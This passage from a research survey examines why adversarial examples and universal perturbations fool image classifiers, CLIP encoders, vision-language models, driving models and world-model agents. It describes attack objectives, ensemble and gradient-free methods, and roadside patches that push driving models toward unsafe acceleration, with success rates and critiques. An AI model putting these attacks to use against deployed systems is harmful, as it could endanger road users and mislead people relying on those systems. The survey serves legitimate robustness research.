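Image i gets its score entirely from its own term in the sum, because the other images are at right angles to it. An attacker can use all the terms at once and reach the boundary after a distance of √(d/n), which is 1/√n of the image's length, or about 5% with 388 images. The images are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chose the label of the nearest training image would tolerate changes of about 70% of an image's length.

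The vulnerable direction here is the same for every training image, up to sign, because the weight vector is built from the whole training set. The example is consistent with the linear explanation and also shows where the weights come from. Two such classifiers trained on sets of images at right angles to each other would have unrelated weight vectors. Perturbations would therefore transfer between classifiers only if their training images had patterns in common, as different sets of handwritten digits do.

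Nonlinearity can also cause errors when a classifier is fitted to a finite set of examples. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) argue that a classifier's average error can shrink during learning while its largest error shrinks much more slowly. They illustrate this by fitting polynomials to two training points, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at 1. One family of polynomials gives xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ, which changes sign only at ½. Another gives curves that oscillate. Its degree-3 curve is u(2u² − 1), where u = 2x − 1, and it is negative between x = 0.5 and about x = 0.85, although those points are closer to the positive example.

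This mechanism is closer to the 2013 pockets explanation than to the linear one, because the errors come from bends in the function between examples. Barati and colleagues concede that it does not explain transfer between different architectures. Each family of functions bends in its own places, so the mechanism also gives no reason to expect one perturbation to work on many images.

### Features that predict the label

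Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns help them classify images. They call these patterns non-robust features. For two classes, Barati and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image that is positively correlated with the label. A feature is non-robust if an adversarial perturbation makes it much less useful for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust features in standard datasets. When they removed these features from the training images, the networks they trained were less accurate but also less vulnerable.

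Their relabelling experiment is a more surprising test. They perturbed each image until a trained network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still learned to classify unaltered images correctly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list this result among six facts that an explanation of adversarial examples should cover.

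A linear example shows how this is possible. Suppose an image has one large entry equal to its label y, which is +1 or −1, and 100 small entries equal to 0.05y. A classifier that adds up all the entries gives an image with label +1 a score of 6. If an attacker lowers every entry by 0.1, the score falls to −4.1. This changes the sign of the small entries but only lowers the large one from 1 to 0.9.

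Suppose the experimenter chooses each image's new label by coin toss and perturbs only the images whose label changes. In the training set, the small entries then always match the new label, while the large entry matches it only half the time, so a new classifier has to rely on the small ones. The small entries of unaltered images match the true label, so the classifier labels these images correctly, even though half of its training labels didn't match the most visible part of the image.

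Everything in this example is linear. Montanari and Wu note that non-robust features are compatible with near-linear networks. Ilyas and colleagues explain why training would give weight to so many faint directions, which the 2014 argument does not. Jetley and colleagues identified class-linked directions that networks need for ordinary accuracy, which supports this explanation.

If a faint pattern really predicts "cat", two networks trained on different photographs can both learn it, and adding it to an image will affect both, which explains transfer. The definition of a feature does not by itself imply universality, because a feature can be any function of the image, and the change that activates it may differ from one image to the next. In the linear example, the same change works on every image because the example is linear.

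### More features than dimensions

Another proposed cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, reads 1,000 ImageNet logits from a layer with 512 dimensions. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. With more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. This causes few problems on ordinary inputs as long as most features are inactive.

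An attacker can make many small overlaps between features add up, just as many small pixel changes add up in the dot-product argument of 2014. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others, each by 0.1, and total interference below 0.2 has no effect on the network's output. An ordinary image that activates one of the others at full strength produces interference of only 0.1. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.05 produces 0.5, which is well above the threshold.

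In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea in linear networks. Each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes one logit per class. Because the labeling rule is known, the researchers could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct label.

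Four classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), are enough to show the effect. If x is the evidence for each class, the logit for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the logit for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. With the evidence (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), these logits are 0.8 and 0.7, so the network correctly chooses class 1. Changing each entry by 0.03 can give (0.97, 0.83, 0.23, 0.07), with logits of 0.74 and 0.76. The network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If each class had its own dimension, changes of 0.1 would be necessary, and by then classes 1 and 2 would have equal evidence.

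But overlap is harmful only when it is unequal. If three class directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, they all overlap equally, so evidence for one class lowers the logits of the other two by the same amount and cannot change which of those two is higher.

In general, the perturbation that raises class t most relative to class s under a 2-norm budget is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

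where E is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two logits. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When m equalled k, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

This result refines the linear explanation, because all of these networks are linear but only some are vulnerable, much as in Tanay and Griffin's artificial problem. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks work, but they attribute the vulnerability to how the features are arranged. They also dispute part of the non-robust features account, arguing that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network encodes it.

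Their experiment on transfer is the most informative part. They trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data and tested each network's adversarial examples on the others.

| How evidence for different classes occurs together | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% ± 5% |
| In fixed pairs of classes | 33% ± 18% |
| In a cycle, with neighbouring classes often active together | 98% ± 11% |

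When features occur independently, each network can arrange them differently. Correlations in the data restrict the choice, because a network performs better when features that often occur together don't interfere with each other. With cyclic correlations, all the networks learn nearly the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, and rotating the hidden space does not change the best perturbation. On this account, networks share adversarial examples because their data have the same correlations.

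### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the logits of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each attack, they computed how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's logit. They compared these values with the overlaps between the classes' directions in the final layer, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

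Some of this correlation is built into the comparison. An attack that follows the gradient changes the other classes' scores according to their overlap with w_t − w_s, as distorted by the network's derivatives, even if that overlap isn't what makes the network vulnerable. The two-dimensional layer also lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 at the weakest weight decay tested (a penalty on large weights) to 0.79 at the strongest.

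The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the narrow layer was made narrower. If overlaps in the final layer were the main cause, widening the layer should have made the networks more robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

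Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, so an attack raises the reconstruction error instead of changing a label. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable. With attacks computed directly from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. The arrangement of the features also mattered, because vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks placed them in opposite pairs.

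Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary network, clean images activated an average of 126 features, FGSM examples 128 and PGD examples 351. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, as PGD did. FGSM did not, which suggests that single-step attacks can work without doing so in the last stage.

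Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. This is unexpected if superposition makes networks vulnerable, because adversarial training should then reduce it. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features. By this measure, four features count as four if they are equally active, but as about 1.2 if one accounts for 97% of the activity.

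On two-class tasks, PGD training raised this count by up to a factor of two. On ten-class tasks it could lower the count by up to 60%, and narrow networks lost features where wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features and late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust networks add features if they have spare capacity and drop them otherwise. This contradicts the simple prediction, but both groups rely on whichever features an autoencoder recovers, and they measure different things. The 2026 survey therefore treats the role of superposition in ordinary deep networks as unresolved.

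Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. He used the same kind of small reconstruction network, but made 30 of its 100 features 30 times as strong as the rest. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all of them at the two highest levels. This result partly follows from the design. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length. At the highest sparsity, that budget was roughly five times the full strength of a weak feature, so an attacker could easily overwrite one. Elimadi also defines the weak features as non-robust because of their size, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as ones that also help to predict a label, and this network had no labels to predict.

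Universality is harder to explain by superposition than transfer is. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks, the best perturbation for a pair of classes is the same for every image, but only because the networks are linear, so this would also hold without superposition. Gorton and Lewis do not include universality in their list of six facts. They do include the noise-like appearance of perturbations, which they attribute to the many unrelated features that an attack activates. However, targeted universal perturbations often contain visible shapes and can dominate a network's logits, which suggests that they carry features of the target class rather than working mainly through interference among unrelated features.

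## Universal perturbations against transformers and vision-language models, 2021–2026

Almost all the universal perturbations of 2016 to 2021 targeted convolutional networks that classify images into a fixed set of classes. Many later systems differ in one or both respects. Vision transformers replace convolution with self-attention, which lets each image patch influence how the network processes every other patch. Image-text models compare a picture with any sentence a user types. Driving systems and game-playing agents output actions instead of labels.

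### Transformers and convolutional networks at the same budget

*FG-UAP* (2022) tested its attack on ImageNet vision transformers and convolutional networks, with a max-norm budget of 10 brightness steps. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between h(x) and h(x + v), where h(x) is the vector of last-layer features from which the final linear layer computes the logits. This objective needs no labels. The earlier Cosine-UAP attack uses the cosine similarity of the logits instead. The table gives the fooling rates for three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and for convolutional networks comparable in size to the smaller two.

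| Attack | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-UAP | 90.8% | 94.7% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| FG-UAP | 92.5% | 95.4% | 83.5% | 96.4% | 85.6% |

The transformers are harder to fool, but only by 3 percentage points for the smallest pair and 13 for the next. Even DeiT-S has a fooling rate of 83.5%, higher than VGG-16's under the 2016 algorithm at the same perturbation budget. The figures also depend on the attack. DeiT-B has the lowest fooling rate of the three transformers under Cosine-UAP, but under the stronger attack its rate rises by 16 points and exceeds that of DeiT-S.

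Convolutional networks and transformers differ much more in how well perturbations transfer. The next table gives the range of fooling rates when a perturbation made for one network is applied to another, for six convolutional networks and the three transformers.

| Computed for | Tried on | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Another convolutional network | 39–96% |
| Transformer | Convolutional network | 22–57% |
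| Transformer | Another transformer | 20–37% |
| Convolutional network | Transformer | 13–32% |

The size of the perturbation alone may explain much of the lowest of these rates, since the comparison does not include random noise. In 2016, random vectors changed 10% of CaffeNet's labels, under a different norm. All nine networks classify ImageNet photographs, so learning the same task does not guarantee a shared vulnerable direction. Convolution seems to give networks more in common, whereas the three transformers share less, even though they belong to one family.

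*FG-UAP* explains universal perturbations by neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer features to converge towards their class average late in training. This would make images of one class respond similarly to a perturbation, but it does not explain why a perturbation works across classes. Perturbations computed from only 32 images, augmented with rotations and flips, fooled ResNet-50 on 93.4% of images, even though at least 968 of the 1,000 classes had no image among the 32.

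*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) also finds vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but it finds MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, especially vulnerable to universal attacks. Removing convolution is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

The training method may matter as much as the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tests networks pretrained on unlabelled images. Under one universal attack, a ViT-B transformer trained with DINO kept 64.1% accuracy, while a ViT-B trained with MoCoV3 fell to 16.0%. Two ResNets came in between, at 25.9% and 35.1%. Another attack left the ResNets at about 68% but reduced all four transformers to exactly 0.10%. A network that gives every image the same label would have that accuracy, so the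 result could reflect either a completely successful attack or a numerical fault.

The order reverses for visible patches, which fool transformers more often than convolutional networks, at least when the attacker computes a new patch for each image. A network's resistance to faint patterns is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that DeiT is fooled much more often than ResNet when an attacker can change the pixels in one small square of the image by any amount. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), DeiT-S was 16.3 points less accurate than ResNet-50 under a single-patch attack, although it was 18.7 points more accurate against PGD with a very small max-norm budget.

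### Objectives without a list of classes

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Training on image-caption pairs from the web makes each image's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The text embeddings act as the weight vectors of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, and the user can change them by writing new sentences.

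An attacker who doesn't know the list cannot aim for a particular decision boundary. One option is to push images away from their captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, do without captions and push each image away from its own original embedding:

minimise the average of sim( f(x + v), f(x) )

Here sim is cosine similarity. This is the loss from *FG-UAP* with CLIP's image encoder in place of the classifier's feature layers. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text t instead of a class:

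maximise the average of sim( f(x + v), g(t) )

The same change in an image's embedding can change its label with one list of classes but not with another. Suppose a perturbation moves the embedding of a dog photograph from (1, 0) to (0.28, 0.96). The embedding of the sentence "a dog" is (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.8 to both. If the list also contains "a cat" at (0, 1), the similarity of "a cat" to the photograph rises from 0 to 0.96 and the label changes. If the only alternative is "a bus" at (0.6, −0.8), its similarity falls from 0.6 to −0.6 and the label remains "a dog".

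A single FGSM step from the original image also fails with the untargeted loss. At v = 0, the two embeddings are identical, so their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues instead start from a random perturbation and repeat small signed steps with projection, as in the earlier minibatch attacks on classifiers.

### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

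Attackers can improve transfer by computing a perturbation against several models at once, but this becomes expensive when each step needs a gradient from every model. Huang and colleagues keep a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders and use only a quarter of them at each step. They choose the encoders with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2·ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and n is the total over all encoders. A high Rᵢ means that the perturbation has not yet moved that encoder's embeddings much. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely tried. If n is 100, an encoder with an average loss of 0.9 after 40 uses gets a value of 1.38, while one with a loss of 0.5 after 10 uses gets 1.46 and goes first.

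They tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, with a max-norm budget of 12 brightness steps. Their success rate is the share of the original performance that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 30% counts as 50%. The figures are therefore not fooling rates. The table gives averages over the nine encoders. The last column measures how well an encoder finds the right caption for a photograph.

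| Perturbation computed for | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Average of eight datasets | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (TRM-UAP) | 27.0% | 55.7% | 42.0% | 34.9% |
| Several ImageNet classifiers (Meta-UAP) | 30.9% | 79.3% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| One CLIP encoder (C-PGC, a CLIP-specific method) | 40.4% | 63.7% | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| One CLIP encoder (X-Transfer's loss) | 31.2% | 72.7% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
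| Pool of 16 | 56.0% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Pool of 32 | 62.8% | 86.9% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4% | 87.6% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

Perturbations made for ordinary ImageNet classifiers do nearly as much damage to CLIP encoders as those from earlier CLIP-specific methods. Even one computed for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, removes 42% of the encoders' performance on average. Huang and colleagues took the perturbations in the first three rows from public repositories, so the best control for the pools is the fourth row, which uses the same loss and budget as they do. The main results lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would be useful for low-resolution images such as those in CIFAR-10, where every method in the table does well.

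The number of encoders in the pool matters much more than the rule for choosing among them. Choosing at random from 16 encoders gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the loss-based formula. The varied pool therefore accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 percentage points gained over a single encoder, although Huang and colleagues call the loss-based choice the main driver of their method's success. Using one encoder per step was about as successful as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a graphics processor instead of 8.

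Transfer between architectures is uneven, as it is with classifiers. Perturbations computed for transformer-based CLIP encoders work on convolutional ones, but those computed for convolutional encoders do poorly on transformers. The choice of photographs made little difference, as in the 2020 experiments with unrelated image collections.

Many of the untargeted perturbations contain shapes that look like buildings and fragments that resemble lettering. CLIP encoders associate them with quite different things, such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produce patterns that resemble those images, which suggests that the vulnerable directions come from the training data.

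Huang and colleagues also tried the perturbations on four open vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. They made the perturbations without using these models or their encoders. The table again shows the share of performance lost, for the pool of 64 and for the best earlier universal perturbation. The captions describe photographs from COCO, and the questions come from the OK-VQA test.

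| Model | Captions, earlier methods | Captions, pool of 64 | Questions, earlier methods | Questions, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% | 53.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 53.7% |

The losses are mostly smaller than for the CLIP encoders and vary a lot between models. On VizWiz, another set of questions, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%, less than under an earlier method. Still, a pattern computed without access to these models disrupts tasks it was not optimized for, probably because the models' image encoders are related to those in the pool.

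### Search without gradients

An attacker who can see only a model's outputs has no input gradient. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations and improves them over 64 generations. In each generation it does the following:

1. It adds every candidate to the same 64 images and counts GoogLeNet's errors. It subtracts a penalty if the candidate's 2-norm exceeds a limit.
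2. It draws small random groups of candidates and makes the best of each group a parent.
3. It builds new candidates by taking each pixel value from one of two parents at random.
4. It replaces a few of the values with random ones and sets others to zero to shrink the perturbation.

The norm limit tightens from generation to generation, and the images change every four generations to keep the perturbation from overfitting to one batch.

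The final perturbation lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet and from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 again lost the least, falling from 81.1% to 58.2%. The mean squared change was under 50, or about 7 brightness steps per pixel value, which gives a 2-norm of roughly 2,700.

The search's contribution is less clear. In an illustrated run, the nearly random patterns of the first generation already produced an error rate of 51.6%. The last generation reached 54.7%, a difference of two images in a batch of 64, while the norm fell from about 110 to 40 on the network's input scale. The algorithm thus kept the error rate roughly constant while making the pattern fainter. The experiment did not test random noise of the final size, which would show whether the search also found a harmful direction.

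Natural evolution strategies, another method of this kind, stay closer to the linear approach. The attacker measures the loss with a small random pattern added to the current perturbation, and again with the same pattern subtracted. Averaging many such patterns, each weighted by its difference in loss, estimates the gradient. The attacker takes a step along this estimate as if it were the gradient.

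### Driving systems

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used natural evolution strategies to design visible patches for roadside advertising panels. They tested the patches only in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three vision-language models that describe a scene and recommend an action.

In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the patch is on a bus shelter. The loss compares the model's answer with a sentence advising the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. To make the patch less sensitive to viewing conditions, the researchers averaged the loss over small random shifts and changes in brightness and contrast. The table shows how often each model recommended the unsafe action. The last row comes from a summary that otherwise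 uses the crosswalk figures.

| Patch optimised for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

On every model, the patch optimised for LeapVAD alone did at least as well as the patch optimised for all three. Results were a few points higher in every case for a highway scenario, in which a billboard patch was meant to make the model steer towards a barrier.

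Fernandez and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use CLIP-based image encoders. But the two highest raw success rates for transferred patches are between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. With three models and five runs per combination, the experiment is also too small to show why transfer differs between pairs of models.

A bigger problem is the lack of a control patch. The baseline runs had no patch, so some of the measured effect could come from having any conspicuous pattern beside the road. The patch may still be largely random after the 150 steps of the search. Each step tries 20 random patterns on a patch with 786,432 values, so if the loss is close to linear, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of only about √(20/786,432), or 0.005, with the true gradient. Testing a random pattern or an ordinary advertisement in the same place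 would help show how much of the effect comes from the optimization.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a faint pattern to the whole camera image and assumes full access to the model. It attacks three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Because these outputs are numbers rather than labels, the attack pushes each in a chosen direction, steering to the right and acceleration upwards, and gives more weight to whichever is lagging. The manuscript carries a 2023 journal number, and the networks are older than the vision-language models above.

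The maximum change was 2 brightness steps for simulated video and 5 for real video. On simulated clips, the average steering error was 29.2° for the CILRS model and 25.6° for the related CILR model, with speed errors of about 20 km/h. On real clips, the third model, MotionTransformer, had a steering error of 3.5° and a speed error of 11 km/h. MotionTransformer also receives images of the scene's motion, which the attack did not change.

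These perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense. The researchers computed one pattern for each clip of 15 to 66 frames and tested it on the same frames, so the results do not show whether it works on another road. The tests were also offline, and the real videos were recordings, so a wrong steering angle did not move the car or change the next image.

The shared pattern did much more damage than attacks that computed a separate perturbation for every frame. On CILRS, FGSM caused an average steering error of 1.0° and an iterative attack caused 16.6°. The best perturbation for a single frame is at least as damaging as a shared one, so the per-frame attacks must have been far from optimal. FGSM also took its signs from the gradient of the sum of two losses, and acceleration responded much faster than steering at first, so its weak effect on steering is poor evidence that the network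 is strongly nonlinear.

### World-model agents

A world-model agent learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses those predictions to choose its actions. DreamerV3, a well-known design, summarises past images in an internal state and estimates future reward with a part of the network called the critic. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked DreamerV3 agents in simulated tasks, including making a two-legged figure walk and playing the Atari game Pong. The attack changed pixels across the full 64-by-64-pixel image by up to 24 brightness steps, more than twice the usual limit for ImageNet.

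The attack first runs PGD on 600 frames to find perturbations that lower the critic's estimate. It stacks these as the rows of a matrix and keeps the 32 leading singular directions, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with boundary normals. During play, it adjusts only the coefficients of these 32 directions and smooths them over time. The perturbation still changes from frame to frame, so it is not strictly universal.

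Restricting the attack to 32 of 12,288 dimensions made it stronger. It reduced the walking agent's reward by 26.1%, compared with 12.6% for PGD on all pixels. A random subspace of the same size reduced the reward by 6.9%, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number. With a good enough search, PGD on all pixels can lower the critic's estimate for a single frame at least as far as the restricted attack. Its weaker effect on the reward suggests that how well an attack fools the critic on individual frames is a poor predictor of how much it disrupts behaviour over a whole episode.

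Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that uses one fixed pattern for all frames. It reduced the walking agent's reward by 23.3%, close to the new attack's result. The difference could be chance, since each figure is a mean over five episodes. The fixed pattern was much less effective in Pong, where it lowered the score from 21 to 18, while the new attack lowered it to 3.

### Defences and closed models

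Adversarial training still helps ordinary classifiers against perturbations made with newer models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which uses CLIP to compute targeted universal perturbations for other networks, reports that its attack is less effective against robust CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Adversarial training protects CLIP encoders more narrowly. Huang and colleagues report that it does not make them robust to other kinds of perturbation, such as patches or changes limited by their 2-norm.

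The universal adversarial training of 2018 worked well for convolutional classifiers, but it trains against a perturbation chosen to raise the loss on known labels. A version for CLIP would have to use captions or embeddings instead, and protect against lists of classes written after training. Success on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for image-text models.

For driving, Fernandez and colleagues tried combining the recommendations of several models, but this lowered the patches' success rate only to 58% to 64%. Averaging over time is also unlikely to help much, because transferred patches affected 65% to 79% of the frames in the crosswalk scenario. *UniAda* and *CIVA* measure attacks and do not test a defence.

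None of these experiments attacks the image encoder of a closed frontier model. The nearest case is LeapVAD, which uses GPT-4 in its language system but an open model, Qwen-VL-7B, for vision. The four models in the X-Transfer experiments are also open, and none is newer than 2024. Their image encoders resemble those in the attacker's pool, but an attacker cannot assume the same of a commercial system with an undisclosed encoder. The success rates for open models therefore do not establish whether current closed models are vulnerable to the same perturbations.
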